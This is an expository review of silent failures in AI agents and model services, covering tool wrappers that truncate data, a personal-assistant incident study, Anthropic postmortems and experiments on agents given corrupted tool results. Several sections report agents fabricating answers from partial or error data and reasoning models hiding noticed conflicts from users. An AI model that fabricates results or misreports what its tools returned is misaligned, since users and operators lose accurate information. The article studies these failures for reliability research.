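A harmless limit in a tool can lead an agent to make a false claim. A search of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 records. Someone who knows about the limit can work around it, but an agent may describe the 1,000 as all the records. Empty results can also be ambiguous. For a clinical trial that hasn't reported results, the ClinicalTrials.gov website displays "No Results Posted", but the wrapper returns an empty set of outcomes and a success status, so the agent can't tell whether the results don't exist or the retrieval failed.

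The agent also caused one of the ClinicalTrials.gov failures. When asked for studies with violations of a reporting law, it searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" and found nothing, because the correct search term was "FDAAA 801". Singh and colleagues noticed that the agent usually told the user about loud failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete. They give no rate for this.

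As the authors acknowledge, they tested where they already expected problems, so the 91 failures in 198 tests are not a failure rate either. They also counted features that exist on a website but not in its API, such as KEGG's tools for mapping genes onto biological pathways, and an agent can't receive a false success from a feature it can't call. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The paper attributes another missing KEGG feature to the wrapper, although the API lacks it too. The division between API and wrapper is therefore rough, but the examples show that much of the information was lost before the agent received a reply.

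### Faults that never began

These tools resemble components in gray failure in that an ordinary monitor detects no fault. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, reports only four observed failures in 1,170 tool calls by the model Sonnet 4.5, a success rate of 99.7%, but cautions that a successful call may still use the wrong filter or return incomplete data. An operator who watched only the error rate would consider the tools healthy even if the user received a wrong or incomplete answer.

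Most of the faults in this section are interface mismatches, so the failing calls never worked. Restarting the people search won't make it accept "engineering". Isolating the service, as a cloud operator might isolate a slow machine, would remove a tool that works for "marketing".

A permanent fault is easier to fix in one respect, because engineers can reproduce it at will and a correction helps every later caller. Demirbas's view that gray failures come from incomplete specifications also fits these tools better than it fits clouds, because a schema can list 18 department names in one line, while hardly anybody can specify everything that a storage service's clients need.

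Some mismatches begin on a specific date. In 2020, Lightspeed reduced the maximum page size in its search from 10,000 records to 1,000, but the search continued to accept larger requests. A program that requested 10,000 records from a shop with 4,000 products would have received all 4,000 before the change and only 1,000 afterwards. Lightspeed announced the change, but if a program's developers missed the notice, the program would have degraded silently, because the search returned no error.

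A tool can start returning incomplete results because its data has grown, even if the tool itself hasn't changed. Google warns developers not to add pagination to an existing list method, because a client with 75 records would suddenly receive only the first 50. With a page size of 100, the client would get a complete list until its collection reached 101 records, and then the same call would return an incomplete one.

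## Failures behind green dashboards in agent and model services

Some silent failures go unnoticed until a system has run for weeks. The few published records of agents and models in daily use show how long it can take to discover such failures and who eventually does.

### Eight weeks of one assistant

Wu studied his own personal assistant, an agent system that runs on a single Mac and sends its results over WhatsApp and Discord. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly summary of the user's notes, as well as 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks of its rules and settings.

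Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. By his count, the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. He sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Quirk of the operating system** | 1 | The Mac lacked a common timeout command, so a safety program reported every tool as unavailable |
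| **Wrong assumption** | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| **Lost or diluted error** | 5 | An alert gave only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" when a provider's free quota had run out |
| **Fabrication** | 4 | A digest announced the release of a version that existed only in internal notes |
| **Missed step or blind diagnostic tool** | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

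The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external drive. macOS was blocking scheduled programs from accessing the drive, and it also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu rejected six explanations before he found the blocked access attempts in the macOS log.

In the 13-hour failure, a health check silenced the assistant. The agent had saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename that the software reserves. If that file contains any text, the model has to reply with a fixed acknowledgement unless something needs attention, and another program removes these acknowledgements before they reach the user. The model therefore answered every message, but the user received none of the replies.

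A person reading the output was the first to notice about 70% of the failures, sometimes only because a digest looked shallow. Unit tests caught almost none, but this is partly circular, since Wu wouldn't have counted a failure as silent if a test had caught it. His review of the first 15 incidents is better evidence. The automatic checks already in place could not have fully prevented any of them, and in 12 cases nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent a recurrence of 13 of the 15.

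Sixty-seven of the checks were also broken. For months, they ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. Wu discovered this when he deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed.

All these figures come from one system with one unusually attentive operator. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped him build the system, classified the incidents without independent coders. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper.

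### How an error message became news

One of the fabrications began in a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 notes. The job had a language model summarise the notes in batches, then combine the summaries. One note, copied from the web, contained a malformed character that cut off a request to the model. The program that handled the request rejected it with an HTTP 400 error.

The job's logging function wrote this error to the same channel the job read its summaries from, so the job cached "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as a summary. The model then received a set of error messages with an instruction to find themes in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine report.

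Every program in this chain worked as its developers intended. Wu added several protections, but the decisive one was three characters of code that sent log messages to a separate channel.

Wu calls this behaviour fail-plausible and considers it strictly worse than gray failure. A gray failure leaves the monitor without evidence of a problem, whereas a fail-plausible system gives the person reading its output false evidence that all is well.

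This describes the Hugging Face report well. A simple text search could have found the error messages while they were in the cache, but that evidence was gone once the model had turned them into industry news. The user was a client of the system, so under the 2017 definition there was no gray failure until the user doubted the report.

But Wu's claim that only systems with language models fail this way is too strong. Faulty chips can also return wrong results that look normal, and in one of Wu's own four cases the misleading output came from an ordinary script. When a model call failed, the script presented leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that a model had written it. The result passed casual inspection for weeks. A language model makes the problem worse because it can build a plausible story around almost any input. In another case, an automatic warning ended up in the assistant's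 chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for giving a system program full disk access.

### A program that reads the output

Wu's October 2026 follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tests a program that takes over some of the reading. The program uses five fixed rules to search the assistant's reports for signs of past fabrications, such as error codes in the text or repeated filler. If a rule matches, a language model judges the report and must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation it can't find in the report.

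Wu first worked out which of 24 past incidents such a program could have caught. It could have fully covered only three and partly covered five. The other 16 left no suspicious text to read, for instance because a job had never run.

Tested alone, the rules caught all six fabrications of known kinds and raised no false alarms on four sound reports. They missed all four fabrications of new kinds, including an invented conference acceptance. The language model might have recognised some of these, but by default it receives a report only after a rule has matched.

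The program raised no alarms in a 26-day trial or in the 12 recorded days after Wu allowed it to trigger alerts. Wu had promised not to treat a quiet period as success, so he gives no figure for its accuracy in use. Later, on 18 August, the operator noticed that a nightly report contained an invented credibility label and too high a rating for a social media source. The program had missed both errors, and Wu added a sixth rule to catch them.

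The program itself had ten silent failures during the study. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a sound report and then flagged the report as truncated. In another, it reported that its verdicts affected the assistant's quality score when they did not.

Wu discovered a much longer failure on 28 September, only because an unrelated count was zero when it should have been positive. For about five months, two jobs had been saving notes with options that the note-writing program didn't recognise. The program discarded the content, saved a note containing only the first option, printed "recorded" and reported success. The 327 resulting notes went into the search index and the nightly summaries.

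This was an interface mismatch, like the people search that ignored a company size. It probably began around the end of April, so it was already happening while Wu was collecting incidents for the first study. That study could include only failures that somebody had found, so its maximum of 60 days was too low even for this one system.

### Three bugs behind a month of complaints

An agent also depends on its language model, which often runs on another company's servers. If the model gets worse, its replies can still arrive on time with status 200. In August 2025, this happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces users' complaints to three bugs that overlapped:

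| Bug | Effect | Share of requests | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing error** | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September |
| **Wrong server setting** | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | Not published | 25 August to 2 September |
| **Compiler bug** | The server sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Not published | Late August to 12 September |

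The dates run to the main fixes. The corrected routing took until 18 September to reach every platform.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. To write each token, the server chooses among the most probable candidates, which Anthropic found with a fast, approximate method. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

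The routing error harmed some users far more than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange tended to go there too. Suppose everyone sends 100 messages and 0.8% of all messages go to the wrong server. If the errors fall at random, about 55% of users get at least one bad reply, usually just one. If each user always stays on the same server, 0.8% of users get 100 bad replies and everyone else gets none. The company's overall average is 0.8% in both cases.

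During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud were much less exposed. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

### Why the evaluations missed it

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and sent the change to a small group. None of these checks revealed the problem. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, and it acknowledges relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

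A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one (both figures are invented). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the score falls by 0.16 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts the score by about 1.3 points. The test would need around 250,000 questions for the fall to be twice the typical chance variation. At the 16% peak, the fall would be 3.2 points, and 1,000 questions might have been enough to detect it.

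Even a large test would miss a routing error if its questions didn't pass through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch this kind of fault.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a different criticism from the commenter Mike Hearn. He noted the apparent lack of unit tests and objected that Anthropic planned to rely even more on evaluations. He has a point about the compiler bug, since a program can check whether the most probable token is still among the candidates. But such a test, run in isolation, could easily miss a bug that appears only with certain workloads.

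Users began reporting the decline in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating late that month, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, after a routine change to request routing sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

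Detailed user reports eventually helped Anthropic "identify and isolate these bugs", according to *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. Anthropic reversed the faulty change for the older model Opus 3 after users reported problems that matched the compiler bug.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again the following spring, this time because of three changes to Claude Code, which Anthropic described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* in April 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming. The changes did not affect the API that other companies use to reach the models.

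The deletion bug was a silent failure in the harness. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context, so the model has a record of why it made earlier edits and tool calls. To save money, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the harness deleted it again at every later turn in that session. The agent kept working with less and less of this record, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

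The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

Each deletion also changed the text that the harness sent to the model, so the server could no longer reuse stored work from the previous request. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that people were using up their allowances too quickly. Monitoring how often the server reused stored work might therefore have detected the bug without any need to evaluate the model's answers.

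The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a wider set of evaluations and removed instructions one at a time. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after introducing it.

Anthropic deliberately reduced reasoning after internal tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter delays, and it announced the change inside the product. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The software worked as planned, but by the users' standard this was a gray failure.

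According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, measured the decline by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes are similar. Her method required sessions from before the decline, which a user who started in late March would not have had.

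Averages can hide delays as well as errors. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* investigates complaints about Codex, the company's programming agent. Users reported that tasks took much longer than expected, but OpenAI's measurements showed no general slowdown and even some improvement. In a few sessions, OpenAI found that the model was retrying tasks with longer timeouts. Such retries can make a task slow even if the service answers each request quickly.

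### Faults between the application and the model

Some companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that distributes them among several model providers and switches to another if one fails. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five faults in such gateways, two of them silent.

Pandey and Singh found one of the silent faults while testing whether conversations kept their content after a switch to a backup provider. With five conversations at once, almost all did. With 100, the success rate fell to about 28%. The software kept all the histories in one shared store and didn't lock it while waiting for a model to reply, so parts of one conversation could end up in another, and a slower request could overwrite a message that a faster one had just saved. Every request still returned status 200. The faulty code was in their own test system, so the 28% doesn't describe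 any commercial gateway, but a gateway that shares histories the same way could have the same fault.

The other silent fault affected tool calls in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. A model can request several tool calls at once, and the gateway passes them on in pieces, each numbered to show which call it belongs to. LiteLLM numbered every call 0, so an agent's requests to open two files could be joined into one invalid string. The application saved the string in the conversation history, and an error appeared only at the next turn, when it looked like a network problem. LiteLLM's developers have since fixed the bug.

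Pandey and Singh also reserved a category for faults in the model's own behaviour, but left it empty because they found no report that met their standards. They take this as evidence that such faults are hard to document. The category is also empty because they searched only public bug reports for three gateways and rejected general complaints that a model had got worse. The August 2025 complaints about Claude were often just as general, yet they had precise technical causes that only Anthropic could trace.

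### Who noticed, and when

The cases differ mainly in whether anybody using the system could recognise the harm:

| Case | Who or what revealed it | What still looked healthy | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error | Users | Anthropic's evaluations | About a month |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Users | Code reviews, tests and staff use | 15 days |
| Invented Hugging Face crisis | The person reading the report | Automatic tests and checks | Hours to days |
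| Empty notes in Wu's assistant | A count that should not have been zero | The note-writing program's success message | About five months |

Obvious failures can end much sooner than silent ones. On 2 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI caused login failures, delays and wrongly rejected requests for about two and a quarter hours (OpenAI, 2026).

The two Claude cases fit the 2017 definition, but the clients had weaker evidence of a fault than clients have in a typical cloud failure. An Azure customer who can't log in to a virtual machine knows at once that something is wrong, while someone who gets a poor answer from Claude can't easily tell a fault from an ordinary mistake.

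Anthropic also had less specific evidence than the Panorama detector, whose reports identify the component and the operation that failed. Anthropic's users could often say only that answers had become worse. They were using different models on different platforms, and three bugs affected them at different rates.

With slow hardware, operators often knew about the slowdown and spent weeks looking for its cause. In Wu's system, noticing the failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. In the clearest example, the model that wrote the nightly summaries used the empty notes for months. It was a client of the faulty program, but it never reported that anything was missing.

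## What agents do with plausible wrong results

Researchers measure how often agents overlook silent failures by causing the failures themselves, since a single assistant like Wu's can't show the rate. They insert a program that alters some of the tools' results before they reach the agent. They then know which results are wrong, and can compare the agent's behaviour with and without the fault.

### A broken calculator

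In an early experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (*Tools Fail*, 2024) gave five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's output. In the faulty version, they changed a digit of the output, added or removed digits, or reversed its sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up steps to justify it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than with no calculator.

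A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, made some of the weaker models much more accurate. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to accept or reject each output. The larger models could reject most of the wrong ones, even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. The smaller models tended to accept wrong outputs when they weren't warned and to reject correct ones when they were. All the models became much worse at spotting errors when the correct answer was above a million.

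In this test the model could see the whole problem, and the researchers had directed it to a single number. An agent on a longer task has to notice the fault while working on something else.

### Explicit errors and corrupted values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents under those conditions in 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, such as a file system, a travel booking site and a trading platform. Each trial had at most one fault. Three kinds of fault gave the agent an explicit error: the call timed out, the tool was no longer available, or the tool rejected a parameter as unknown. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a corrupted value of the usual type, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with one item missing.

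The agents used six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Another language model read each tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The judge had no information about which trials contained faults.

| What the agent received | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
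|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Unavailable tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Rejected parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Corrupted value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three types of explicit error 91.3% of the time. They noticed timeouts and unavailable tools equally often, although a timeout calls for another attempt and an unavailable tool calls for a different plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of a result.

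Agents objected to corrupted values about twice as often as to correct ones, so content had some influence. But if agents object to 26.8% of results regardless of content, they would have objected to some of the corrupted values anyway, and the corruption itself prompted an objection only about 44% of the time (1 − 41.2/73.2).

The judge was also imperfect. On 92 trials that a person coded as well, the two agreed in 86%.

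### Why the end states barely changed

Kraishan also compared the final state of each simulated service with the state the same model had reached without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, because the models' actions vary between runs. Trials with a corrupted value matched 60.4% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only an unavailable tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9%.

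The corruption left end states largely intact because it altered only the value sent to the agent. The service's own data stayed correct, and later calls worked normally. If an agent reads a wrong count of liver samples and reports it to the user, the catalogue does not change, so a test that checks only the catalogue will not detect the error. The end state changes only if the agent acts on the number, for example by ordering more samples.

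Success scores can hide silent failures even when a wrong value affects later steps. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports that corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the test episodes that researchers could track, and about two-thirds of those episodes still passed.

Noticing a fault also doesn't guarantee recovery. Among faults of the same type, the odds of reaching the expected end state were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had objected to the result. After Kraishan adjusted for differences between models, the advantage shrank and could have been due to chance.

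### False alarms and missed faults

An operator might want to use an agent's objections as a fault detector. How well this works depends on how common faults are. Suppose that 5% of a tool's results are silently wrong, and that Kraishan's rates apply to every result. Out of 1,000 results, the agent would react as follows:

| | Agent objects | Agent accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong result** | 29 | 21 | 50 |
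| **Correct result** | 255 | 695 | 950 |
| **Total** | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

An engineer who investigated all 284 objections would find a wrong result in only 29 of them, or about 10%. For half the objections to be right, agents would have to object to only about 3% of correct results instead of 26.8%. The agent's acceptance does reduce the risk of a wrong result, but by less than half, from 5% of all results to 2.9% of those it accepts.

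Long tasks make missed faults more likely. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of a silent fault and the agent misses 41.2% of faults, as in the trials. The chance that a given call introduces an unnoticed fault is 0.01 × 0.412, or about 0.4%. Over 100 calls, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00412)¹⁰⁰, or about 34%. The same run would produce about 27 false alarms, so the user would have little reason to take any one objection seriously.

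Both calculations apply rates from one point in 24 simulated tasks to every call an agent makes. The second also assumes that faults are independent, but real faults often cluster. For example, a search that ignores a filter does so every time, so the errors would affect fewer runs but many calls in each.

### Partial data and silent ingestion

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded agents' final answers instead of their immediate reactions. Each agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 30 tasks used real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers knew the right answer to every task and had designed a workaround for each fault.

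In 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents gave a correct answer 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of runs they reported failure or gave no result, and in 17.3% they fabricated, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

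Fabrication depended even more on the type of fault. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and usually admitted failure. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated in 38.3%. In one case an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", although the tool had returned only half the rows and the true total was $48,750.

The 38.3% probably understates the danger. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for instance because the result already had only one row. If all the fabrications came from runs with degraded data, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

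Kaynar and colleagues found little evidence that agents make up answers because repeated attempts have failed and they are running out of steps. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This doesn't prove that retrying makes agents more honest, because partial results never fail visibly, so all runs with partial results fall into the group with at most one retry.

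In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it arrives, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on it. Repeating the call would have returned degraded data again, so the agent needed to look for another source, but it received no error to prompt the search.

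The researchers then tested whether the content of the reply was responsible. They kept the task, the tool and the point of the fault the same, and varied only what the tool returned:

| Reply | Correct answer | Fabrication | Reported failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

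A clear denial more than halved fabrication. It increased the number of correct answers but hardly changed how often agents reported failure, presumably because agents that were told the data was unavailable found it elsewhere. With DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25% to zero. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear message isn't enough for every model.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* reports a related pattern. In its main tests, gemini-2.5-flash was asked for exact values that the tool never supplied. The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool's reply had an error status. When the reply had a success status, 3.5% of answers were dishonest if it broke off before the value, and 45.3% were dishonest if it had the word "REDACTED" in place of the value. Many of those dishonest "REDACTED" answers just repeated what the tool had returned. The model was much better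 at reporting a missing value than at rejecting a useless one, and half a revenue table looks even less like a missing value than "REDACTED" does.

### Temporary and permanent faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark designed to separate faults that disappear when the agent retries from faults that require it to change its plan. ToolMaze has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. It runs each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either temporary or permanent. An agent can succeed by retrying, by using a different tool, or, when no alternative exists, by stopping and reporting why.

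The researchers ran nine models with a standard prompt and again with a warning that tools might fail. The warning also told agents to consider whether values were reasonable and whether fields were missing, and it allowed them to stop if a step was impossible. With the warning, the models on average recovered from these shares of the faults they met:

| | Explicit error | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
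| **Temporary** | 81% | 28% |
| **Permanent** | 38% | 18% |

Agents recovered less often from temporary silent faults than from permanent explicit ones, even though a second call is enough to recover from a temporary fault. Permanent faults are hard to recover from even when the agent knows about them, so making them silent can lower the recovery rate less than it can for temporary faults.

The next table gives success rates for eight of the models. The figures for silent faults are averages of the rates for temporary and permanent faults.

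| Model | No fault | Silent faults, standard prompt | Silent faults, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 7.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 5.9% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 10.9% | 22.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 8.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.0% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.5% | 5.4% | 6.3% |

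The ninth model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 70.0% of tasks when there was no fault. It averaged 31.2% across the four kinds of fault with the standard prompt and 43.6% with the warning.

These losses are far larger than the change in end states that Kraishan measured. ToolMaze's tasks are chains in which one tool's output often becomes the next tool's input, so an agent that accepts a bad value usually fails the whole task. Half of the silent faults were also permanent, whereas Kraishan's corruption affected a single call.

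Many of ToolMaze's silent faults were less plausible than a count of 90 liver samples. They included physically impossible values, contradictions within a reply, missing fields and replies about something else. A careful reader could catch many of these without outside information, which makes the low scores with the standard prompt more worrying and helps explain why a warning to look for such faults made so much difference to some models.

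Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in task success without faults, but only 5 points in recovery. The evidence for this trend is limited, since it comes from only six models, three of them from the Qwen family.

### Wrong results against correct knowledge

An agent has the best chance of rejecting a wrong result when it already knows the right one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) first asked 14 models questions without tools. They then let the models search the web, but rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. When models received the altered results, they gave the wrong answer 68.0% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without a tool, the rate was still 56.4%. All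 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a search.

It is sometimes reasonable for an agent to trust search results over its memory. Models' knowledge goes out of date, and the altered results all agreed with each other, so the agent had only its memory as evidence against them. This justification is weaker for facts that never change. Models adopted the wrong answer 59.7% of the time for those facts, compared with 76.6% for facts that change quickly.

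It is weaker still for arithmetic. The researchers altered the output of a tool that runs code, so that its numbers were between half and twice the right size and had the wrong sign in half of the problems. The models adopted these numbers in 35.5% of cases, although they could solve 85.3% of the problems unaided. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers from the user, they adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% from the tool. The two conditions differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool available, but the gap suggests that these models put unusual trust in computed results.

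Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger models on 90 questions:

| Model | Adopted the wrong answer | Adopted it after a correct answer without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

Each model had only one attempt per question, so the differences between them mean little. All four did better than the average of the original 14 models, though they still adopted about half of the wrong answers. Later models may behave differently.

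### Does written reasoning help?

In Kraishan's trials, reasoning variants of models, which write out long intermediate thinking before they answer, were no better at handling faults. Across 450 matched pairs, they treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and reached the expected end state about equally often. The gap in noticing faults was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, while the gap for DeepSeek was small enough that it could be due to chance.

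Kaynar and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect when they reran their four models without any written reasoning, so that each agent produced only its next action. Correct answers stayed at about 45%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data.

Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning. Kraishan compared models that did a lot of thinking with models that did less but could still comment on results as they worked. A little written reasoning may prevent many errors even if a lot more adds nothing. Except for Claude, Kraishan's paired models also differed in more than the length of their thinking.

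The studies also measured different outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, while Kraishan counted only what the agent wrote after the faulty result, so a model that noticed the fault in its private thinking but did not mention it would count as having missed it.

Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two Qwen3 thinking models gave a code tool's wrong number as their answer. The models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and it usually contained the correct value. But the smaller model's final answers warned the user in none of the 355 runs, and the larger model's in only 12 of 173.

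Thinking still improved the answers themselves. The thinking version of the smaller Qwen3 model adopted 63% of the plausible wrong answers from search, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. For the larger model, the figures were 58% and 76%.

Written reasoning therefore seems to make agents less likely to use a bad result, but it doesn't reliably lead them to report it. Kraishan's comparison can't show whether the reasoning variants missed more faults or only mentioned fewer. That difference matters to an operator who relies on agents to report faulty tools only if somebody also reads the private reasoning.

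### Asking agents to check

Telling an agent to check its tools takes little effort, and researchers have tried several ways of doing it. A compulsory second look produced the highest accuracy. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and corrupted at most one tool result in each attempt. When the agent submitted its solution, the harness prompted it to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, and then submit again. With this step, both models solved every problem in which a tool result had been corrupted.

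Optional checks helped much less. When agents could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, they did so in only 7 of 54 corrupted trials, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. All seven reviewed trials ended with a correct answer, though agents may have asked for a review mainly when the error was easy to spot.

Other experiments used instructions alone. The table sets them beside the compulsory second look:

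| Experiment | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | After each call, check that the result is what you expected | Objections to corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report missing data and never make up a value | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but rose from 38% to 40% with partial data |
| Yang and colleagues | Verify conflicting results with further tool calls | Adoption of wrong results fell from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for code |
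| Zhu and colleagues | Expect faults, look for unreasonable values, and switch tools or stop | Success with silent faults rose from 7.9% to 38.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and from 8.4% to 9.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | State whether the tool returned a usable value before answering | Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% |
| Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi | Check the whole solution, then submit it again | Accuracy rose from 72% to 100% for Haiku 4.5, and from 82% to 100% for Sonnet 5 |

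*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also reports modest gains from a sceptical prompt. On a question-answering test in which 30% to 70% of results were corrupt, the prompt raised the scores of a Qwen and a Llama model by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

Much of the variation comes from the evidence available to the agent. The mathematics problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, so the agent could find the error on a second look. The fault was also temporary, and in 11 of the 55 corrupted trials with a second look, the agent had repeated the same call and received the right value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the faulty replies contained unreadable text, empty fields or other signs of failure, most of which the instruction listed. Partial data has no such signs, so an agent that doesn't know its table is incomplete can follow an instruction never to make up a value and still report the wrong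 total.

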